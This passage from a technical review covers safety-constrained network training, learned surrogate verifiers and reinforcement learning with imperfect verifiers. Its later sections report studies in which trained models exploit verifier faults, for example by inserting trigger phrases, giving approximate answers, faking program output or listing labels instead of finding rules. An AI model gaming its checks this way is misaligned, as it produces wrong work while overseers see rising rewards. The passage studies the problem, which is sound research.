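Training on counterexamples corrects the network one point at a time, and a correction at one point can cause a violation at another. Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, call this a "whack-a-mole" problem. The alternative is to compute the reachable set, which contains every output the network can produce from a given set of inputs, and train until this set avoids the unsafe region.

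An over-approximation of the reachable set takes less computation. It may include outputs that the network cannot produce, but it leaves out none that it can. Take the small network

y = max(x + 1, 0) − max(x, 0)

with x between −1 and 1, and suppose that y must stay below 1.5. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts y between −1 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1, because both terms depend on the same x. If the upper bound were below 1.5, it would prove the constraint. Since it is 2, a loss based on it penalises a network that already complies, and training changes the weights until the bound also complies. The gradient search used with differentiable logics errs in the other direction, because it can miss the worst violation but cannot invent one.

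Exact reachable sets avoid this penalty but require a lot of computation. In *Constrained Feedforward Neural Network Training via Reachability Analysis*, Chung, Dai and colleagues (2021) represent the set as a collection of polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. A layer of n neurons can split each polytope into 2ⁿ pieces. Training a network with ten hidden neurons and about 50 parameters took 5 hours, compared with half a second without the constraint. The network avoided the unsafe region, but its error on the main task rose from 0.0039 to 0.0127. Some of that increase was unavoidable because the function it was learning passes through the unsafe region.

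Chung and Kousik use a representation with continuous and binary variables, whose size grows linearly with the number of neurons. Their loss is 1 − r, where r is the factor by which the input set must grow or shrink for the network's outputs to just touch the unsafe region. The network is safe with some margin if r is 1.2, but if r is 0.8 it is unsafe even after the input set shrinks to 80% of its size. The method was fast for networks of up to 240 neurons, although checking whether the outputs overlap the unsafe region is NP-complete.

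Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, use over-approximations that run in parallel on graphics processors, and penalize large reachable sets when training controllers and models of a robot's motion. Their experiments include quadrotors, robots that push objects, and systems with up to 72 dimensions. These dimensions are system variables, so the figure is not comparable with Chung and Kousik's 240 neurons. Chung and Kousik object that over-approximation limits the solutions training can find, because it rules out safe networks whose bounds are loose.

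### Solver cost, network size and missing certificates

The usual objection is that exact checkers handle only small networks. Belle and colleagues report that existing verification methods do not scale to the very deep networks common in practice. Giacobbe and colleagues ran into the same limit on a very small scale. When they joined up to ten nonlinear conditions with "or" in a loop guard, learning still scaled well, but verification started to become the bottleneck.

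This objection is serious when the constraint concerns the network itself, such as a rule about its behaviour on every possible input, but much weaker when the constraint concerns a single output. RAINFALL's checker examines a program and its assertions, not the language model that wrote them, so the size of the model does not matter.

Some properties, such as "this picture looks natural" or "this summary is fair", have no known form of certificate. Abate lists supermartingale proof rules for reaching a target, staying safe, returning to a region repeatedly, and combinations of these. All of these rules need a formal specification and a mathematical model of the system. Participants in the seminar that Belle and colleagues describe warned that verification research concentrates on a narrow set of properties, whose practical importance may not match the effort spent on them.

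A proof rule and a valid certificate guarantee only the behavior of the modeled system. For example, a Lyapunov function for a pendulum's equations proves that any pendulum following those equations will settle. The proof does not apply to a real pendulum with more friction in its joint or a weaker motor than the equations specify.

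## Whether a surrogate trained on decidable cases can be trusted beyond them

A certificate can settle a case, but when nobody finds one, training has to rely on an estimate. A learned surrogate can provide that estimate, but its labels come only from cases in which the exact check finished. Advocates of learned surrogates expect them to be accurate on unsettled cases too, while sceptics reply that nobody can tell whether they are.

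### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes the sceptical case in *Learning and logic*, an essay on the website Arbital. His example is a program f that takes two inputs and returns 0 or 1. The program is short but takes far too long to run. Given x, the task is to find a y for which f(x, y) = 1. If f were fast, a network could try different values of y and receive a reward whenever f returned 1, but f is too slow for that reward to be computed.

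A model that assigns probabilities to logical sentences can be trained only on those simple enough to evaluate, such as "f(3, 8) = 1", because correcting its probabilities requires knowing the answer. It therefore gets no training on hard sentences. Christiano finds it plausible that a model trained on easy cases of a simple function, such as multiplication, would also work on hard ones. But judging logical sentences draws on many different abilities, and he would not be surprised if models that did well on easy sentences behaved pathologically on hard ones.

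People could also label the hard sentences with their best guesses, but the model would then learn to predict the guesses, including the wrong ones. Some recent systems do something similar. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) describes R-Zero, in which one language model writes questions for another and the second model's majority answer serves as the label. This label becomes less reliable as the questions get harder. The majority of nine independent yes-or-no votes is right 90% of the time if each vote has a 0.7 probability of being right, but only 27% of the time if that probability is 0.4.

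### A game of consistency

Christiano's alternative needs no labels for hard sentences. A learner P gives every sentence a probability, and a challenger A searches for sentences whose probabilities cannot all be right. When A finds an inconsistency, training penalises P and rewards A.

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Splitting | P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) |
| Instances | P(φ and an instance of φ) = P(φ), for a general statement φ |
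| Rewording | P(φ) = P(ψ), if φ and ψ are obviously equivalent |
| Observations | P(φ) = 1, for every observed fact φ |

Suppose P gives probability 0.9 to "this program never halts" and 0.6 to "this program is still running after 1,000 steps". The second sentence is an instance of the first, so the probability that both hold must be 0.9. By the splitting check, the second sentence alone must then have probability at least 0.9, not 0.6. A can expose this error without running the program and without anyone knowing whether it halts.

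These checks are powerful in principle. If P passed all of them, its probabilities would form a distribution over the possibilities that fit the observations. A can also force P to give the right result for a computation by checking one step at a time. It can make P respect mathematical induction too, although induction is not one of the checks. Suppose P assigns high probability to φ(0) and to the rule that φ(n) always implies φ(n + 1), but low probability to φ(1,000,000). By repeatedly halving the interval, A can find two neighbouring numbers between which P's probability drops, using about 20 queries. That drop conflicts with the high probability P assigns to the rule.

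One of Christiano's two main objections to his own scheme is that A may keep asking trivial questions that have no bearing on the sentence the designers care about. P will always be inconsistent somewhere, so the game never ends, and P becomes consistent only on the kinds of questions that A tends to ask. Christiano writes that without a solution to this problem, "the whole thing is useless". He considers rewarding A for questions whose answers are correlated with that sentence according to P, or training a separate function to judge relevance, but finds no principled reason to expect either to work.

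He also objects that consistency may be too weak a test. Mathematicians also learn from statistical patterns and from arguments that fall short of proof, but A cannot use these to penalise P. Human judges could accept a wider range of arguments, though A would then have an incentive to mislead them.

The weakness is clearest for undecidable questions. If a program runs forever but the accepted axioms cannot prove that it does, P could assign probability 0.99 to "it halts" and still pass every check, as long as it also assigns probability 1 to "it is still running after n steps" for every number n. Christiano calls the scheme extremely preliminary and reports no experiments with it.

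### Why the errors never run out

Some errors are unavoidable however the surrogate is trained. For an undecidable property of inputs of unlimited length, such as whether a program halts, any surrogate that always stops and answers yes or no must be wrong on infinitely many inputs. If it were wrong on only finitely many, a second program could store the correct answers for those inputs in a table and return the surrogate's answer for all others. That program would always stop and always be right, so it would decide the property, which is impossible.

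The argument works even if nobody knows what is in the table, as long as a correct table exists. Further training does not help, because the same argument applies to the retrained surrogate.

No program can recognise exactly the inputs on which the surrogate is wrong, because reversing the surrogate's answer on those inputs would then give a decision procedure. A surrogate that is allowed to answer "unknown" can avoid all errors, but it must then answer "unknown" on infinitely many inputs.

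The theorem implies that a surrogate will be wrong on infinitely many inputs, but it gives no error rate. Infinitely many errors can still be rare, just as there are infinitely many square numbers but only one in a thousand of the numbers up to a million is a square. The theorem also doesn't apply if inputs have a maximum length, as they do for any real network. There are then finitely many inputs, so a complete table of correct answers exists, although it would be far too large to build and nobody may know how to fill it in. Undecidability therefore rules out a surrogate that is correct on all inputs of unlimited length, but whether a particular surrogate is accurate enough on the programs a network actually writes has to be tested.

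### What logical induction guarantees

A surrogate that can never be perfect might still become more reliable over time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) construct an algorithm with this property in *Logical Induction*. It gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities each day as a slow theorem prover produces new proofs.

"Logical Induction" treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Traders are programs that decide which shares to buy and sell each day, within a time limit that is polynomial in the number of the day. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. A market that no such trader can exploit is called a logical inductor.

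The traders play much the same role as Christiano's challenger. Suppose φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, and a trader buys ten shares of each for $5. If the prover then establishes "φ or ψ", the shares are together worth at least $10 in every remaining possibility, even if neither sentence is ever proved. If the market kept offering these prices, the trader could repeat the purchase forever, so the prices have to change. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if a market paid out only on proofs, its prices would be predictions of provability. Valuing shares across consistent possibilities lets unprovable sentences have probabilities above zero.

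This design also addresses the problem of relevance. The market must withstand every efficient trader, so any inconsistency that one of them could exploit forever must eventually disappear. But the design requires an enormous amount of computation.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove several results about halting for lists of programs that can be written out quickly, with the nth program due on day n.

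- If every program on the list halts, the probability that the nth program halts, as judged on day n, approaches 1. This is true even if the programs run for vastly longer than n days.
- If every program provably runs forever, that probability approaches 0.
- If the programs run forever but no proof of this exists, the probability that a given program halts stays above 0 in the limit. However, the probability that the nth program halts within f(n) steps approaches 0 for any computable function f, however fast it grows.

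So a learner can, in a precise sense, carry a pattern over from settled cases to cases the prover is still far from settling. But each result holds only in the limit. For any tolerance ε, the error on the list stays below ε after some day N, with no bound on how large N may be. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so a market could give every theorem a probability of zero for the first billion days and still qualify. Training ends after a finite number of steps, all of which could come before day N.

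It is also impossible to calculate in general how long to wait. Suppose a computable function gave, for each sentence and each ε, a day after which the sentence's probability must exceed 1 − ε if it is provable. To find out whether a sentence is provable, run two searches side by side:

1. Look for a proof of the sentence.
2. Look for an ε and a day past the deadline on which the probability is still 1 − ε or less.

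If the sentence is provable, the search for a proof succeeds. If it is not, its probability converges to a value below 1 and eventually misses a deadline. One of the searches always ends with the right answer, which would make provability decidable. But provability is undecidable in any theory that can describe computer programs, so no such function exists.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It shows that good judgement about undecided sentences is possible in the long run, but gives no reason to trust a particular network at a particular training step.

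### Larger formulas

The best evidence that learned surrogates generalize to larger problems comes from Neural#DNF, the network that estimates weighted model counts for formulas in disjunctive normal form. Abboud and colleagues trained it on formulas with up to 5,000 variables and tested it on 348 formulas with 10,000 variables and 116 with 15,000. The table shows how often its estimates were close to those of KLM, the sampling algorithm that supplied its labels.

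| Test formulas | Within 0.1 | Within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 variables | 99.95% | 87.37% |
| 10,000 variables | 97.13% | 79.89% |
| 15,000 variables | 94.83% | 72.41% |
| Both larger sizes, clauses of 13 variables | 82.5% | 40.0% |

Accuracy fell gradually as formula size increased, but much more sharply for formulas with 13-variable clauses. Abboud and colleagues explain that the counts for these formulas fluctuate widely at the larger sizes. During training, this had happened only with shorter clauses, so the network had not seen it with clauses of this length. Formulas with clauses of 21 or 34 variables have counts close to zero, and the network made no errors on them at either tolerance.

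Abboud and colleagues also trained a version that passes information around the formula for 32 rounds instead of 8. On formulas of familiar size, the two versions were almost equally accurate, at 99.83% and 99.95% within 0.1. On formulas with 15,000 variables, the 32-round version fell to 87.93%, about seven points below the 8-round version, a difference that testing on familiar sizes would barely have revealed.

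KLM took about 40 minutes on a 15,000-variable formula with three variables per clause, while the network took a tenth of a second. Because KLM still finished, anyone who doubts the network on larger formulas can label some of them with KLM and compare the results. That check may be impossible for an undecidable property.

Satisfiability has been harder for neural networks. Selsam and colleagues introduced NeuroSAT in 2019 and trained it only on whether each formula was satisfiable. According to Abboud and colleagues, learned solvers of that period worked only on instances with around 40 variables and struggled to generalise to larger ones.

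Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, trained NeuroSAT and a successor, QuerySAT, on random formulas with up to 256 variables and compared both with two classical methods that search by changing one variable at a time. The percentages in the table are for new formulas of the same sizes. The thresholds estimate how many clauses per variable each method can handle as formulas become very large. Very large random formulas are almost never satisfiable beyond 4.267 clauses per variable for 3-SAT (three variables per clause) and 9.931 for 4-SAT.

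| Method | 3-SAT solved | 4-SAT solved | 3-SAT threshold | 4-SAT threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | 47.5% | 3.8 | 8.1 or less |
| QuerySAT | 92.4% | 66.6% | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8% | 82.6% | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 99.98% | 95.2% | 4.2 | 9.8 |

QuerySAT came close to the classical methods on 3-SAT but fell well behind on 4-SAT. Both networks got worse at 1,024 variables, four times the largest training size, while the classical methods remained stable. The networks needed more rounds of computation on larger formulas, as flood fill does on larger mazes. Skenderi and colleagues therefore increased the number of rounds at test time in proportion to the number of variables.

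NeuroSAT did much better when trained without a solver's solutions than when trained to reproduce them. This fits Christiano's hope that a learner can improve without being given the answers, although here a program can easily check any proposed assignment and reject a wrong one. A surrogate's wrong verdicts are used in training without such a check, so these results are only limited evidence about surrogates.

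### Harder questions

A problem can be harder without being larger. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested whether language models trained on easy questions improve on hard ones. They estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models to six sets of questions, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

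They split each set into ten groups by difficulty, trained models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. The models improved mostly on groups close in difficulty to the one they were trained on. The gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models did worse than before training.

Earlier results were more encouraging. As Kordi and colleagues recount, Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy data often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. Also in 2024, Sun and colleagues found that reward models, which score other models' answers, could generalise from easy to hard problems even when models trained to produce the answers did not.

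Kordi and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to how researchers measure difficulty. School grade and the number of reasoning steps, for example, were poor predictors of which questions are hard for language models, so a set that people chose as "hard" may contain many questions that are easy for a model.

Their results are a warning, but they don't settle whether surrogates can be trusted beyond decidable cases. A tenth of a question set was often only about a hundred questions, which may be too few to teach a general skill. They also trained models to answer questions rather than reward models, so the more relevant finding here, from Sun and colleagues, remains untested by this method.

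*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) suggests that training on problems whose answers are hard to verify, with an imperfect judge, may be better than training only on easy ones with a more accurate check. The study compares a rule-based program that matches a model's final answer to a reference answer with a language model that judges answers. Problems are classed as easy or hard to verify by the complexity of the mathematical expression in the answer. The table gives the trained models' scores on later tests.

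| Training signal | Easy-to-verify problems | Hard-to-verify problems |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 39.63 | 35.67 |
| Language model as judge | 41.18 | 43.41 |

Hard-to-verify problems made training worse when the rule-based program gave the rewards, because those rewards were less accurate, but improved it when the learned judge gave them. This supports using a learned signal where a simple check is unreliable. But someone could establish the correct answers to these problems with more effort, so a different checker could still verify them.

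### What solved cases can test

The most informative test available is to withhold some of the known answers from training and check the surrogate's predictions against them. For example, a surrogate could train on programs that a termination tool settles within a second and then be tested on programs that take the tool an hour. The time taken by a fixed tool gives a stable scale of difficulty. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* makes this argument for optimisation problems, noting that difficulty measured against a model still in training keeps changing.

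If accuracy drops sharply between the one-second and the one-hour programs, there is little reason to trust the surrogate on unsettled ones. If accuracy stays steady, that is some evidence for trusting it, but unsettled programs may be of a different kind. A program that takes an hour may only contain a long loop, whereas an unsettled one may encode an open problem such as Goldbach's conjecture. Training also changes which programs the surrogate is given, and a verifier can become less accurate as the model it grades improves.

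Even a careful benchmark can hide errors through its choice of cases. Skenderi and colleagues counted a formula as satisfiable only if at least one of the methods they tested had solved it, so a satisfiable formula that no method solved did not lower any method's score. If the share of unsettled cases is known, we can bound a surrogate's accuracy on all cases. Suppose a surrogate is right on 95% of settled programs, but 20% of all programs are unsettled. Its overall accuracy is then between 76% (0.95 × 0.8), if it is wrong on every unsettled program, and 96%, if it is right on all of them.

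New proof methods can narrow that range later by settling old cases, and the surrogate's earlier verdicts can then be scored against the answers. Logical inductors have a similar limitation, because they get no feedback on sentences that nobody ever settles. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's probabilities become unbiased on suitable sequences of decidable sentences if the answers to earlier sentences arrive before the next prediction.

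Consistency checks are the exception, because they also apply to unsettled cases. If a surrogate gives a program a higher probability of never halting than of still running after 1,000 steps, at least one of the two probabilities must be wrong, even if nobody finds out whether the program halts. Passing the check shows only that the two probabilities are compatible.

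## What happens when a network is optimised against an imperfect check

A network trained against a surrogate that agrees with the exact check on 99% of test cases can still learn to produce outputs that fail the exact check. Test accuracy is measured on a fixed set of outputs, but training shifts the network's outputs towards whatever the surrogate accepts. Errors that were rare in the test set can become common because this includes outputs the surrogate accepts wrongly.

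Suppose a network's answers to a hard question are correct 0.1% of the time. Another 1% are wrong but always accepted by the check, and the remaining 98.9% are wrong and rejected. The check is right about 99% of these answers. Suppose training then multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor until the rejected answers disappear. One answer in eleven is now correct, and the check wrongly accepts the other ten.

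### Rewards from a verifier

Most evidence on this risk comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a language model writes several answers to each question, and a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The verifier may be a suite of unit tests, another language model, or a program that compares the final answer with an answer key. No gradient passes through the verifier, as with the proof graders described earlier.

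Many of these studies train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each answer with the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If the verifier accepts one answer out of four, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73, and the others have an advantage of −0.58 each. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If all four answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so learning stops if the verifier accepts every answer.

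### The signal factor J

On average, a wrong answer earns the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. A correct answer earns 1 minus the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. GRPO subtracts the group average, so only the difference between the two matters:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports error rates that Cai and colleagues measured for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

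| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 0% | 10.4% | 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502 |

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how J affects training. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then in the simplest case

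rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Errors become rarer if J is positive and more common if it is negative. According to Rad and colleagues, as long as J stays positive, noise in the verifier affects how fast p tends to zero but not whether it does.

They tested this on Python programming problems by randomly flipping a test suite's verdicts while training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba. The model's accuracy was about 12.8% before training.

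| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after 1,410 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicts the direction correctly, but the two rows with J = 0.3 differ. This may be because σ in the equation also depends on the kind of error. When most answers are wrong and many of them pass, the rewards vary a lot, and dividing by their standard deviation shrinks the signal. At 12.8% accuracy, the equation predicts that learning is 52% as fast as with a perfect verifier if the verifier makes only false negatives, and 23% as fast if it makes only false positives. At 95% accuracy the order is reversed, with speeds of 14% and 54%.

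The gap between the two MATH-500 verifiers is larger under the same calculation than under J. On a question that the model being trained answers correctly one time in ten, the rule-based verifier gives 94% of the ideal speed and the language-model verifier gives 31%. J therefore overstates how useful the language-model verifier is on hard questions.

### What J leaves out

J is an average over all wrong answers and all correct ones. Suppose two verifiers each accept 10% of wrong answers and every correct one. The first chooses the 10% at random, while the second accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, which appears in 10% of the wrong answers. Both start with J = 0.9. If the model learns to include the phrase every time, the second accepts everything and its J falls to 0, while the first's J stays at 0.9.

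*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls errors random if they depend only on whether the answer is correct. Systematic errors depend on some property of the question or answer, such as its format. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the model can produce the triggering property often enough for training to reinforce it.

Verifiers also differ in the kind of error they tend to make. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used programs that compare mathematical answers with an answer key. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers, usually because the model had written them in an unexpected form. They rejected correct answers more often when stronger models had written them.

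Checks that test only part of a requirement tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measures what share of wrong answers each kind of verifier catches. Public unit tests caught 82% to 91% of wrong programs, while constraint checks on logic puzzles caught only 35% to 56% of wrong solutions. A language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught 9% to 13% of the wrong ones.

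All these rates describe particular models at particular times. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier working without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. A model that improves during training may therefore become harder to grade, even if it never exploits the verifier.

### Random errors

Some of the strongest evidence that an imperfect verifier can be good enough comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for every answer to a random share of the questions. With 40% of the questions reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for accurate rewards. With 50% reversed, the model failed to learn.

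J predicts both results. When 40% of verdicts are reversed in each direction, J is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, small but positive, and at 50% it is zero. Lv and colleagues also suggest that wrong answers often contain sound reasoning that is worth rewarding. To test this, they rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the model kept reconsidering its work until it reached its output limit.

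This second experiment weakens the first as evidence of how accurate a verifier needs to be, because a reward that ignores correctness came within six points of an accurate one in peak accuracy on this benchmark. Gupta and Joshi describe a more extreme case, in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

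Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance on programming tasks. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and sometimes reversed the verdicts on a whole group of answers. A reversal changes the sign of every advantage in the group, so reversing with probability p multiplies the average advantage by (1 − 2p). At every reversal rate they tested up to 20%, the final score was within one point of the score from clean training. The 95% interval at 20% is wider than that difference, running from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

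Plesner and colleagues found that reversing verdicts on individual answers did more damage than reversing them for whole groups. With 10% of verdicts reversed, the best score was 0.864 for individual reversals and 0.891 for group reversals, compared with 0.900 for clean training. Reversing a whole group still separates right answers from wrong ones, though with the signs switched, while individual reversals mix the two. Lv and colleagues had assumed that errors in individual verdicts barely matter. Only two runs used individual reversals on this model, so it remains unclear which kind of error is more harmful.

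Training tolerates random errors better than selection does. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) used the same verdicts, with 10% flipped at random, for both training and selection on grade-school arithmetic problems. Selection lost 43% of its attainable gain, while two training runs achieved 91% and 106% of the gain from exact verdicts. In training, the errors average out over about 20,000 verdicts (8 answers per question, 32 questions per step and 80 steps).

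The claim that noise affects only speed is less well supported. Rad and colleagues' runs ended after a fixed number of steps, with accuracy still lower for noisier verifiers, and they say they cannot tell what accuracy longer runs would have reached. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more computation, in the form of more answers per question, closes the gap. In two small Qwen models, the gap persisted even after a substantial increase.

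In theory, the loss can be lasting when training penalises the model for moving too far from its original state, as many methods do. The reward pushes the model towards correct answers with a strength proportional to J, the penalty pulls it back, and training settles where the two balance. With a smaller J, that point is closer to where the model started, and more training doesn't move it. This may explain some of the large losses in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which used such a penalty. Gupta and Joshi put the loss from random flips in those experiments at 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

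### Errors the model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues built verifiers with known faults to see which faults cause lasting harm. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract several decimal numbers, a task where a program can always compute the true answer. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a faultless verifier.

Moderate random errors in the verifier delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Systematic false negatives had much the same effect, even in an extreme test where the verifier rejected every answer written in English. The false-negative rate started near 100%, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified, and both models then learned arithmetic.

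Systematic false positives did more harm. When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close to the correct one, the models quickly learned to give approximate answers. By about step 50 nearly every answer passed, so the advantages within each group were close to zero. Accuracy stopped rising well below the level reached with a faultless verifier.

Other faulty verifiers accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was a polite opener, the models added it to mostly sound arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary, compared with 85.6% for a faultless verifier. When the word was one associated with computer code, the models imitated a program and made up its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

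Egashira and colleagues explain the difference using a trigger's conditional advantage, which they define as the average true advantage of the answers that contain it. The four answers in the earlier group had advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. A trigger that appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58)/2 = 0.58, while one that appears only in wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

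They repeated the experiment with many three-word triggers. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common triggers with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a positive conditional advantage also spread, because the model learned them together with correct behaviour. Rare triggers with a negative one faded, because training on genuine successes made them even rarer.

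A verifier with a lower initial error rate can still produce a worse model. In one test, some versions of the verifier accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, while another accepted both. The one-sided versions accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models trained with them did worse, especially OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided fault steadily pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

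These experiments isolate the effect of each fault, but the researchers chose the faults by hand and made them easy to trigger. Training against an ordinary verifier might never expose its weaknesses.

### Faults tied to particular questions

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied an ordinary verifier, the unit tests in MBPP. MBPP is a widely used collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and some wrong programs always pass them. An extended version of MBPP has about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems, rewarding it with the original tests in one set of runs and the additional tests in the other, then used the additional tests to grade the models from both sets on new problems. Zhang registered the main predictions before collecting the data.

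The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the model trained with them was only 0.20 points worse on new problems, and a loss of more than 0.75 points was unlikely. Some of the inflation was harmless, because the additional tests can also reject acceptable programs. In an audit of all 2,821 programs that only the weak tests accepted, about 48% were wrong.

The share of wrong programs earning rewards did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Zhang found no sign of a deliberate shortcut. Two other small models gave similar results. A likely reason is that the faults do not carry over from one problem to another, unlike the polite word in Egashira and colleagues' experiment, which earned a reward everywhere. A program that mishandles an empty list may pass the three tests for one problem, but writing it does not raise the reward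 on the next.

Zhang limits the conclusion to short training runs of models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A larger model might find a more general weakness, such as tests that tend to leave out unusual inputs.

Wrong answer keys also tie errors to particular questions, but they can do more damage. Zhu and Kang used a model's own mistakes as the answer key. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, this lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. An account of the work, published by the investment firm Bridgewater (2026), calls such data "destructive". It adds that the "100% noisy" data in earlier experiments had looked harmless because much of it was correct.

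If every answer in the key is wrong, the verifier rejects all correct answers and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative and accuracy should collapse. The actual loss of 9.8 points is serious but smaller than that, evidently because the pretrained model's existing abilities limited the damage.

### Verifiers that are themselves trained

Learned surrogates most closely resemble neural-network verifiers. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics using a rule-based program to check its answers, then added a small language model to reconsider the answers the program had rejected. They tried the small model as released and after fine-tuning it to verify answers. For the answers the program rejected, the table gives precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that were accepted.

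| Verifier used in training | Precision | Recall | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | – | – | 55.0% |
| Rules and untuned model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3% |
| Rules and fine-tuned model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6% |

The fine-tuned verifier was better on both static measures, but training against it produced a model that was worse at maths. Rewards kept rising while accuracy, as judged by the much larger model GPT-4o, fell behind. Gupta and Joshi report that the two diverged at about step 450. The trained model had learned to write patterns that the verifier wrongly accepted as correct answers. Huang and colleagues then tested many verifiers with similar meaningless patterns. Verifiers that wrote out their reasoning often accepted them, whether or not they had been fine-tuned, while those that returned only a verdict did so much less often. One verdict-only verifier also showed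 no sign of being exploited when used for training.

Plesner and colleagues observed a similar separation when they used a language model as a verifier to predict whether each unit test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached when the tests were run during training. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, its score peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the reward from the verifier kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers did not establish what the model had learned to exploit.

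Gupta and Joshi describe more severe cases. One verifier tended to accept answers that began with a stock phrase, and by the end of training 94% of the model's outputs consisted of that phrase. In another study, five of ten runs on a mathematics dataset collapsed, mostly into outputs with no content.

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, have similar problems. When researchers used one of these scores as the reward for the whole answer, a small model's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71% to 31%. With another process reward model, 43% of the apparent improvement disappeared when the researchers reworded the solutions without changing their logic.

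Optimisation can also exploit a verifier that is an ordinary program. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) put realistic bugs into programs that check mathematics, code and structured data, and found that optimisation exploited them to get high rewards for incorrect outputs. Gupta and Joshi also describe a logic task in which models had to find a general rule, but the program checked only their labels for the given examples. Some models learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule. This is a separate problem from bugs, because the program checked the labels correctly but did not test whether the models had found a rule.

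### How far the type of error explains the disagreement

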